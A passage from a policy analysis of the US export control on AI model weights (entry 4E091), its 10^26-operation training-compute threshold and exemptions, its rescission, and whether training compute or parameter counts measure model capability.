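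Collecting and curating the training data did not count either, but generating it could. Developers often train a small model on text written by a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. If the limit covered only the small model's training, a developer could easily avoid it by keeping the large model at home and exporting the small one.

To close this route, BIS required developers to add the operations spent generating unpublished training data if more than 10% of a model's training operations involved such data from a single other model. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations spent training it. Different versions of a generating model counted as one model, and no operation was counted twice.

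The clause is ingenious but hard for an exporter to apply, especially one who is not the developer. The exporter needs to know which models generated the training data, what share of the training each accounted for, and how much compute was used to train the largest of them. The clause also applies only to unpublished data, so a developer could leave the large model's training out of the count by putting the generated text online, though competitors could then train on the same text.

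### Why compute, and why 10^26

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It cited research showing that performance depends on the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the amount of compute, and a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". However, a control list requires comparing models whose architectures and training methods differ. The next section covers the evidence on how well the proxy works for such comparisons. BIS also pointed out that developers set a compute budget before they start training, so the original developer, at least, has a figure long before export.

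BIS wrote that better measures of capability than compute might become available, and that it would consider them when they did. But it set no date for reviewing the weights limit, although the same rule scheduled annual reviews of how many chips each country could buy.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because it judged that a control on models trained with less compute would be ineffective, since developers already stored the weights of such models at sites around the world and foreign suppliers offered comparable ones. It also said that technical experts from across the government agreed that the next generation of models, above the threshold, would significantly reduce the barriers to activities that threaten national security.

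The claim about models below the limit rests on foreign availability, the same argument that had pushed up the limits on computers. It does not show that those models were safe, and BIS acknowledged that they had "shown concerning capabilities". The claim about the next generation was a forecast, and BIS offered no test results to support it. The limit therefore matched the upper end of what was already in circulation, which was also about where officials expected the danger to begin.

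### Published weights and the models built on them

Note 1 to the entry exempted published weights, whatever their training compute. This followed existing practice, since American export rules generally don't apply to published information. As a result, an American developer faced a presumption of denial if it applied for a licence to send a controlled model to one company in Brazil, but it needed no licence to post the same weights online for anyone to download.

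In defending the exemption, BIS said that no open-weight model was then known to have been trained on more than 10^26 operations, and that the best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones. No known model therefore needed the exemption in January 2025. Small research groups used open-weight models to study safety, and small companies built translation tools on them. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said that the government would keep watching.

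People often train open-weight models further for their own purposes. Under Note 1, the derived model stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a number defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. BIS's preamble, the explanation printed ahead of the legal text, gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25. However, the entry is the operative text, and its figure is also more plausible because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26. The 10% figure sometimes given for this allowance applies, in the entry, to the clause on generated data.

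### How Note 2 moved the limit

Officials knew that somebody would eventually publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A thief would then have no reason to steal a weaker closed model, and requiring a licence for it would achieve nothing. Note 2 therefore exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take, with the most efficient published training methods, to match the capability of the most advanced published model. Capability meant the score on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".

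If T is below 10^26, Note 2 changes nothing, because every model it exempts is already under the limit. If T is above 10^26, it takes over. The effective limit L for a closed model is therefore the larger of the two:

L = max(10^26, T)

The allowance for further training of a published model is the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and T/4, which is always L/4.

BIS did not explain how to calculate T, but the definition implies a procedure. Someone would choose benchmarks and a way of combining them, test the published models and note the best score. They would then work out how scores rise with training compute under the most efficient published methods. T is the amount of compute at which those methods would reach the best score. An exporter could not rely on her own calculation of T. She could classify her model only on the basis of guidance from BIS, or of technical opinions from the US AI Safety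 Institute (the government's model-testing body) and the Department of Energy, and otherwise had to ask BIS for a classification.

### Three invented models

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and it becomes the best open-weight model in the world. BIS then issues guidance that the most efficient published methods could match the model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations. T and L are now both 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and the allowance for further training is 4 × 10^25 operations.

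Three other companies want to export weights.

- Alder is a closed model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its own training took 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^24 operations. But its developer's large unpublished model, with 500 billion active parameters, wrote 4 trillion of those tokens, which is 40% and well over the ten per cent line. Writing them took about 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 operations, and training the large model had taken 3 × 10^26.
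- Birch is a closed model with 300 billion active parameters, trained on 70 trillion tokens. That is 1.26 × 10^26 operations, and later training brings the total to 1.3 × 10^26. None of its training data came from another model.
- Cedar is the new open-weight model after a drug company has trained it further on its own unpublished laboratory records, with 3 × 10^25 operations. The company keeps the resulting weights private.

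| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations counted | 3.05 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 or more? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exempt under Note 1? | No, not derived from published weights | No, not derived from published weights | Yes, 3 × 10^25 is within the allowance of 4 × 10^25 |
| Exempt under Note 2? | No, over 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes, under 1.6 × 10^26 | No, over 1.6 × 10^26 |
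| Result | Controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Before the open-weight model came out, Birch was controlled. Its developer has changed nothing since, and somebody else's publication has freed it.

Alder is by far the smallest of the three models and the only one that needs a licence. It is very likely less capable than the open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the licence requirement is pointless by BIS's own reasoning. The preamble describes Note 2 as an exemption for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". But the note itself compares operation counts, and Alder inherits its developer's count of 3 × 10^26 operations.

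### Whose algorithms?

BIS used benchmarks to find the best open-weight model and converted its score into a number of training operations. That number depends on the training methods assumed, because a more efficient method needs fewer operations to reach the same score. BIS specified the most efficient published methods, but the companies whose closed models the entry was meant to control keep their best methods secret.

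Suppose Birch's developer has private methods that get twice as much out of each operation as the best published ones. Birch, trained with 1.3 × 10^26 operations, would then be as capable as a model trained with 2.6 × 10^26 operations by published methods. It would be well ahead of the open-weight model, at 1.6 × 10^26, and still be exempt. Any private advantage above about 23% (1.6/1.3 ≈ 1.23) would put Birch ahead. BIS almost certainly knew about such advantages, because in its preamble it attributes part of the closed models' lead to "proprietary algorithmic advances".

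The rule could fix this case by assuming each developer's own methods instead of published ones. If its methods were twice as efficient as published ones, Birch's developer could match the open-weight model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations. T for that developer would fall below the ordinary limit, and Birch would stay controlled. But each company would then have a different limit, and officials would need its trade secrets to calculate it. Published methods give one limit for everybody, so the drafters' choice is understandable, even though it errs in favour of the most advanced developers.

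Progress in published methods would normally reduce T, so a model that was exempt in March could need a licence in June, after its owner had sent copies abroad. BIS ruled this out by adding that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This gives exporters certainty, but it also means that the exemption covers more capable models every year, as developers learn to train better models with T operations.

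BIS also did not specify which benchmarks to use, how to combine their scores, or what tools and running time to allow. Most widely used benchmarks at the time measured general knowledge, mathematics and programming, so two models could get the same combined score even if one was much more useful for designing a pathogen. Since exporters already depended on official guidance, a good testing body could have settled many of these details in practice. But that body's judgement would then have been the real control parameter, and the operation count would have been mainly a way to express it.

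### Objections in 2025

Most of the public argument over the rule was about chips, and its entry on model weights got much less attention. Nvidia criticized the rule as soon as it appeared, mainly for limiting chip sales to most of the world.

The Trump administration took over BIS a week after the rule came into effect, and by May it opposed the entire rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the agency as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". The agency promised a much simpler replacement.

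The complaint about complexity is partly right for 4E091. A developer that trains on ordinary text can quickly add up its operations, but one that trains on generated text has to trace where the text came from, and any developer that hopes to use Note 2 has to wait for a government body to publish a number. The complaint about innovation is weaker for this entry, because it did not cover open-weight models or remote access, and BIS had designed it to leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. It would have affected a company that wanted to store its best model in a country outside the partner group, though the licence exception was meant to help in that case.

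The rule also had defenders. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the framework an important step forward in thinking about global access to advanced technology, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*. Jenner & Block, a law firm with no evident stake in the rule, observed that the policy concerns behind it remained.

### From non-enforcement to removal

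Exporters had to start complying by 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. No company ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091, so there is no record of how the entry would have worked.

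The announcement did not repeal the rule; the Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun rescinding it, and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. GAO was reviewing the announcement because Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked in November 2025 whether it was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided that the planned rescission was not yet reviewable but that the instruction not to enforce the existing rule was itself a rule, which BIS had not submitted to Congress.

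Formal repeal took another eighteen months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS had published a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, which left it unclear whether the control on model weights would remain. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described the rule as not formally rescinded.

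The data centre rule described in the previous section removed entry 4E091, along with the clause that extended it to weights trained abroad and the accompanying licence exception, according to Holland & Knight. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the date the rule was published and took effect. 4E091 had been in the regulations for just over 22 months.

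BIS mainly explained the new chip controls, and its announcement, BIS (2026), does not mention model weights. The new rule's text, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, notes that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That is a fair reason to tidy up the regulations, but it does not address whether 10^26 operations was a good limit or training compute a good measure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) highlights BIS's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which the firm takes as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. The rule is interim, and comments close on 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

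## How well does training compute pick out the models of concern?

BIS followed earlier regulators in choosing training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25. In each case the drafters used compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for capability, which is hard to measure but tends to rise with compute. The proxy can fail because models trained with equal compute differ widely in what they can do, and because two people can count the operations in the same training run and get different totals.

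### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case in detail. Their main argument rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and measuring each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known of these laws in 2022. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, they estimated:

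loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If a developer splits its budget between N and D in the best way, their sum falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore leaves about 70% of the removable error.

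A lower loss usually goes with better results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imprecise, and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The correlation also weakens with each step. If compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk each had a correlation of 0.9, with independent errors at each step, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. With 0.8 at each step, it would be 0.51.

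The practical arguments for using training compute are stronger. A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the number of chips and the time it has booked, since one A100 chip running at its peak 16-bit rate for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. BIS pointed out that developers already set a compute budget in advance, and the calculation needs no laboratory or testing staff.

The limit also exempts most developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing time for 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise notes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and that each does so once or twice a year. A developer that evades the limit by cutting compute also ends up with a worse model, at least while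 training methods stay the same.

### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that the existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, although it had only 4.5% as many parameters. She attributed such results to cleaner training data and better training techniques, and warned that scale alone was becoming a poor guide.

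Her examples compare parameter counts, however, and the differences in compute can be much smaller. Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but its developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama used 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as many. Still, Llama-3 8B, released seven months after Falcon, is the better model, so a fixed compute limit can cover a weaker model and miss a better one.

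Hooker also objected that nobody had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. There is still little agreement on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above a set amount of compute, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. They wanted compute to serve as an "initial filter" that brings a model to the regulator's attention, after which evaluations would determine the safeguards. They also proposed that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome its requirements should be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took a similar position. It described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to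 be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the threshold number.

The American control on model weights went well beyond this, since a high operation count alone could lead to a presumption of denial, even for a model that had proved harmless in tests. Heim and Koessler's argument supports using compute to decide which models to examine, but it gives little support to an export control that relies on compute alone.

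### Evidence from newer models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress in language models into the effects of more compute, techniques shared across the industry, and methods particular to one company. For frontier models, the share of performance that compute explains rose over time from 77% to 88%. The training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

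This is good evidence that developers rarely reach the frontier without a great deal of compute. It is weaker evidence for a threshold, because a quantity that grows 5,000-fold will explain most of the growth in anything that rises with it. An export limit has to separate models whose compute differs by a factor of two or ten, and differences in method can easily outweigh compute differences of that size. In the paper's results for mathematics, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 186 times as much out of each operation as one at the 10th percentile. Many of the inefficient models presumably come from developers that are of no concern for export control. But even a tenfold spread in efficiency among serious developers would make a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations as good as another trained with 2 × 10^26.

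Compute can also overstate what a model can do. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any developer had used before, but assessors did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which the article describes as smaller. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' more efficient methods.

### Two ways to count

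Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, largely supplied one. Under the guidelines, developers may calculate training compute from the model's architecture or from the hardware.

The architecture-based method uses the 6ND formula. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

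C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The hardware-based method multiplies four figures:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips actually achieve. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a rounded peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%:

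C = 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Chip-hours and peak rates are easy to document, so most of the uncertainty lies in the utilisation. For example, *Thomson* (2026) is a developer's technical report on a family of mixture-of-experts models, the largest of which took about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. Using utilisation measured while training a smaller model, the developer estimated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the result of assuming a flat 30%.

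One stage in that count has a utilisation of 85%, although large training runs typically achieve well under half of their chips' peak rate. The developer may have an unusually efficient system, or it may have measured something else, such as the share of time its chips were busy. Monitoring software often reports that share, but a busy chip can run far below its peak rate. The Commission's formula uses the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which an engineer could interpret as either measure.

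The architecture-based method has its own weakness, because the 6ND formula leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another. In a network whose layers are 8,192 numbers wide, a common size for a 70-billion-parameter model, there are as many of these operations as the formula counts once the texts reach about 100,000 tokens. Developers usually use such long texts for only a small part of training, but training a model mainly on them could use twice the compute that the formula gives.

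### The Commission's counting rules

As a broad principle in the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects developers of a model that might exceed the AI Act's limit to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, including all compute that directly updates its parameters. The annex also contains several narrower rules.

- Developers count the operations spent generating unpublished synthetic data, including any data they throw away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count.
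- They leave out the operations behind synthetic data that anyone can access.
- They leave out the training of a parent model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one, and of reward models, which score another model's answers during training.
- They also leave out safety testing, failed experiments, exploratory research and calculations that the computer repeats to save memory.
- If they merge the weights of several models, they add up the compute behind all of them.
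- Every operation counts once, whatever its precision. (TPP, the measure for chips, multiplies by bit length instead.)

The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU's limit, without having done anything wrong.

The annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The broad principle clearly covers the resulting updates. It probably covers the attempts too, since they are a kind of unpublished synthetic data, but a developer could argue otherwise. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion active parameters and is pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning it generates 20 trillion tokens, and its developer trains it on a quarter of them.

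| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 |
| Updates from reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 |
| Total without the attempts | 9 × 10^24 |
| Writing the attempts | 2 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^24 |
| Total with the attempts | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Two honest engineers could place this model on opposite sides of 10^25.

Differences between official rules can be larger still. The previous section's invented model, Alder, had 3.05 × 10^26 operations under the American entry, nearly all of them inherited from the large model that generated some of its data. Under the Commission's rules, the developer would count only Alder's own training (1.2 × 10^24) and the generation of the data (4 × 10^24), for a total of 5.2 × 10^24, about 59 times less. If governments agreed on a limit of 10^26 but not on how to count, the same model could be over the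 limit in one jurisdiction and well under it in another.

Under another Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of the relevant legal limit, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model above the EU's limit. If the original developer used 2 × 10^26 operations, a company that knows this can use up to 6.7 × 10^25 on its changes without taking on those duties, but one that can't estimate the figure can use only a twentieth as much. This gives companies a reason to ask the developer for the figure, although an exporter can't make a foreign developer answer.

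### Capability that training compute misses

Reinforcement learning can change a model greatly while adding little to its training compute. DeepSeek took the base version of its V3 model and trained it on problems with checkable answers. In January 2025 it reported that the model's average score on a hard American mathematics competition for school students had risen from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later said this stage took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.79 million it had reported for V3. A limit on compute would treat the two versions as practically the same model. If another company had done the same work, the Commission's rule on modification would not have applied either, because 4% is far below the rule's threshold of one third.

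Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. In 2024 that was a reasonable simplification, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, with one exception, no more than about 14%. They knew that work after pre-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and they wanted evaluations to detect the improvement. But some developers now use much more compute in the later stages. xAI described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as "pretraining scale", and in *Thomson* the second stage of reinforcement learning and one other stage together account for 85% of the compute. Counting only pre-training would now miss a large part of the compute used to train some models.

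A user can also get more from a trained model by spending more compute on running it. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, on a set of real software faults. It repaired 15.9% of them when given one attempt at each, and 56% at least once when given 250 attempts. The model has 21 billion active parameters, so 250 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about 10^17 operations, roughly a ten-millionth of its training compute.

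This method depends on a way to recognise a correct answer, and the researchers used automatic software tests. An attacker trying to get into a computer system can also recognise success, because an attack either works or fails. Someone planning a chemical synthesis has no such quick check, so repeated attempts would help much less.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, because of the combined effect of longer running time, software that lets models use tools, and compression into small models. The 88% share that compute explains in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* concerns something different, benchmark performance across successive frontier models, while Ansari is concerned with what users can get out of a model once they have it. Ansari's question is more relevant to export control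 because the buyer of the weights decides how long to run them and with which tools.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can add capability with even less compute. DeepSeek selected about 800,000 examples, most written by its reasoning model R1, and used them to train smaller open-weight models. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series, scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition after this training. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model, it reached only 47.0%.

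DeepSeek's extra training took very little compute compared with the original training. Alibaba had trained the Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Even if each of the 800,000 examples had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the extra training would have taken about 3 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth as many.

Neither official counting method would reflect this gain. The Commission leaves out the parent model's training. BIS's clause on generated data would not cover such a small, carefully chosen set of examples, because it accounts for less than 0.1% of the smaller model's training operations, below the 10% threshold.

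Specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, can be dangerous at much lower levels of compute. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using small versions of the Arc Institute's Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 had learned from about 2.4 trillion DNA letters, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American limit for model weights.

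These viruses cannot infect people, and the developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Another group could include them without using more compute. Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by setting a separate reporting limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS included nothing similar in its control on weights. The AI Act's limit for general-purpose models does not cover a model that only writes DNA, however much compute its training took, because the Commission normally expects a general-purpose model to generate language, or images or video from text.

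### Who can check the figure?

For now, officials mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to verify these figures.

Outside estimates of training compute are a useful check for some models but are scarce for the newest closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, publishes a table behind its capability index that gives no training compute for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Epoch may still have figures for other closed frontier models of 2026. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the largest estimates in Epoch's database up to August 2026 and cautions that figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may be revised. An official could not safely base a licensing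 decision on such figures.

Researchers know more about how much computing power each company has than about how much goes into each model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers use. But a company's total capacity is a poor guide to the computing power used to train any one model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. An outsider who knew the total exactly could still be wrong by a factor of ten about what went into those runs, and would then have to work out how that amount was divided among several models.

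Records from data centres are more useful. Companies that rent out chips already record how many each customer used and for how long, because they charge by the hour. An official can multiply these figures by the chips' peak rate to get a ceiling on training compute, without knowing the utilisation. For the largest Thomson model the ceiling is 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU's limit, so the developer's doubtful utilisation figure does not affect the legal result. This method could clear most models quickly. It works less well near the limit, and it fails if a developer owns its chips or spreads the work across several providers that do not share records.

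Ansari's hardware paper rates other methods by how soon they could be ready. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site, but they cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation. The most direct method would be a tamper-proof counter on the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and people can access them through the chip's internal software. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

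Even a perfect counter would record only how many operations a chip had performed, and an export official also needs to know which model those operations trained. Researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs of training, which are records that would let an inspector confirm that a particular set of weights came from a particular training run. Ansari places these among the least mature mechanisms.

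Auditors could cover some of the gap in the meantime. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors examine companies' training processes and compute allocation under strict confidentiality. They describe four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit today would probably catch a careless compute count, but a company determined to hide a training run might well succeed.

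### Compute against the six criteria

Foreign availability also makes a fixed threshold hard to maintain. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A threshold that covers only models better than anything freely available would therefore have to change several times a year.

| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
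|---|---|---|
| The exporter can measure it before export | Good for developers, poor for others | A company that adapted someone else's model may not be able to find out the original figure |
| An official can check it | Weak | Chip records can clear models far below the limit, but nothing yet ties a set of files to a training run |
| It tracks the danger | Fair over large differences, weak near the limit | A tenfold difference in efficiency cancels a tenfold difference in compute |
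| It is hard to design around | Fair | Less compute means a worse model under fixed methods, but distillation and longer running time can make up for it |
| It leaves out what is available elsewhere | Poor | The number does not respond to what other developers publish |
| It stays valid between revisions | Poor | Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year |

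## Would a parameter count do better?

Training compute fails as a measure when someone has the weights but not the training records. A parameter count still works because it can be calculated from the weights file. In the most common format, the file opens with a list of the tables of numbers it contains and the dimensions of each. One layer of a typical 70-billion-parameter model has three tables of 8,192 by 28,672 numbers, or about 235 million parameters each. Over 80 layers, these tables account for 56.4 billion parameters. If the file is not encrypted, a customs officer with a laptop can add up the parameters in all the tables in seconds, without running the model or contacting its developer.

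### Where the law has used the count

President Biden's order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required a "dual-use foundation model" to have at least "tens of billions" of parameters, broad training data, a wide range of uses and high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order used compute limits, rather than the parameter count alone, to determine which models developers had to report. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

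The EU's AI Act uses parameter count as a secondary measure. Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The European Commission can also decide that a model poses systemic risk even if its training compute is below the Act's threshold, and Annex XIII lists the number of parameters among the criteria for that decision.

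The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the counting rules in the previous section, use compute instead of a parameter count as the working test for general-purpose models. They convert the billion parameters into 10^23 FLOP. The Commission reasoned that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure.

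The Commission's own examples show how much difference the data can make. It listed eight widely used models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The largest took the least compute to train, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smallest took 1.7 times as much because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the largest.

### Small models that match large ones

According to *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities. A parameter count is a weak one, because a developer can make up for fewer parameters with more data. The scaling law in the previous section gives a rough idea of the cost. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the removable part of the loss is:

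406/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 411/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.28 ≈ 0.0834 + 0.0841 = 0.1675

With 35 billion parameters, the first term rises to 0.1056. To keep the total the same, the second must fall to 0.0619, which takes about 45 trillion tokens. The developer can therefore halve the parameter count if it triples the data, which raises training compute by about half, from 6.3 × 10^24 to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model is also cheaper to run, so a developer that expects many users may do this anyway.

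By the same formula, no amount of data would bring a model with fewer than about 9 billion parameters to that loss. But DeepMind fitted the formula to the data and methods it was using in 2022, and developers have since found better ones. In March 2025 Google released Gemma 3 27B, eight months after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 15 times as many parameters. Google reported ratings of 1338 for Gemma and 1269 for Llama on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A gap of 69 points means voters would prefer Gemma's answer about 60% of the time. Most voters ask everyday questions, so the ratings are weak evidence about dangerous skills.

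Tests with definite answers give a similar picture. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about a thirtieth as many parameters as DeepSeek's R1, and the two developers reported these results:

| | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | August 2025 | January 2025 |
| Total parameters | 21 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 37 billion |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 71.5% |
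| School mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 92.1% | 79.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 6.7% | 30.1% |

Each company tested its own model, so small differences mean little, but the gap on factual questions is large and has a plausible cause. In controlled experiments in 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that language models could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If that holds generally, the parameter count limits how much factual knowledge a model can store, which could matter to someone who wants obscure details of a chemical synthesis. Parameter count seems to limit reasoning and programming less tightly, and a user can make up for some of the missing knowledge by giving the model a search engine or a folder of papers.

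### Total or active parameters?

The French company Mistral AI published the weights of its largest model, Large 4, on 29 October 2026. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, and uses only four of them at each step, plus one that it always uses. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 52 billion active. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that the documentation for the preview version gave an active count of 49 billion.

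Suppose Mistral trained the model on 20 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND then gives very different results depending on which parameter count is used for N.

| Count | N | 6 × N × (2 × 10^13) | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, preview | 49 billion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 17 times lower |
| Active, release | 52 billion | 6.2 × 10^24 | 16 times lower |
| Total | 1.05 trillion | 1.26 × 10^26 | 26% higher |

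The active count gives the right estimate, but an exporter could easily use the total by mistake. The Commission defines N as the total number of parameters because it gives the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. An exporter who overlooked that condition would overstate Large 4's compute 20-fold and could conclude that the model exceeded the former American limit.

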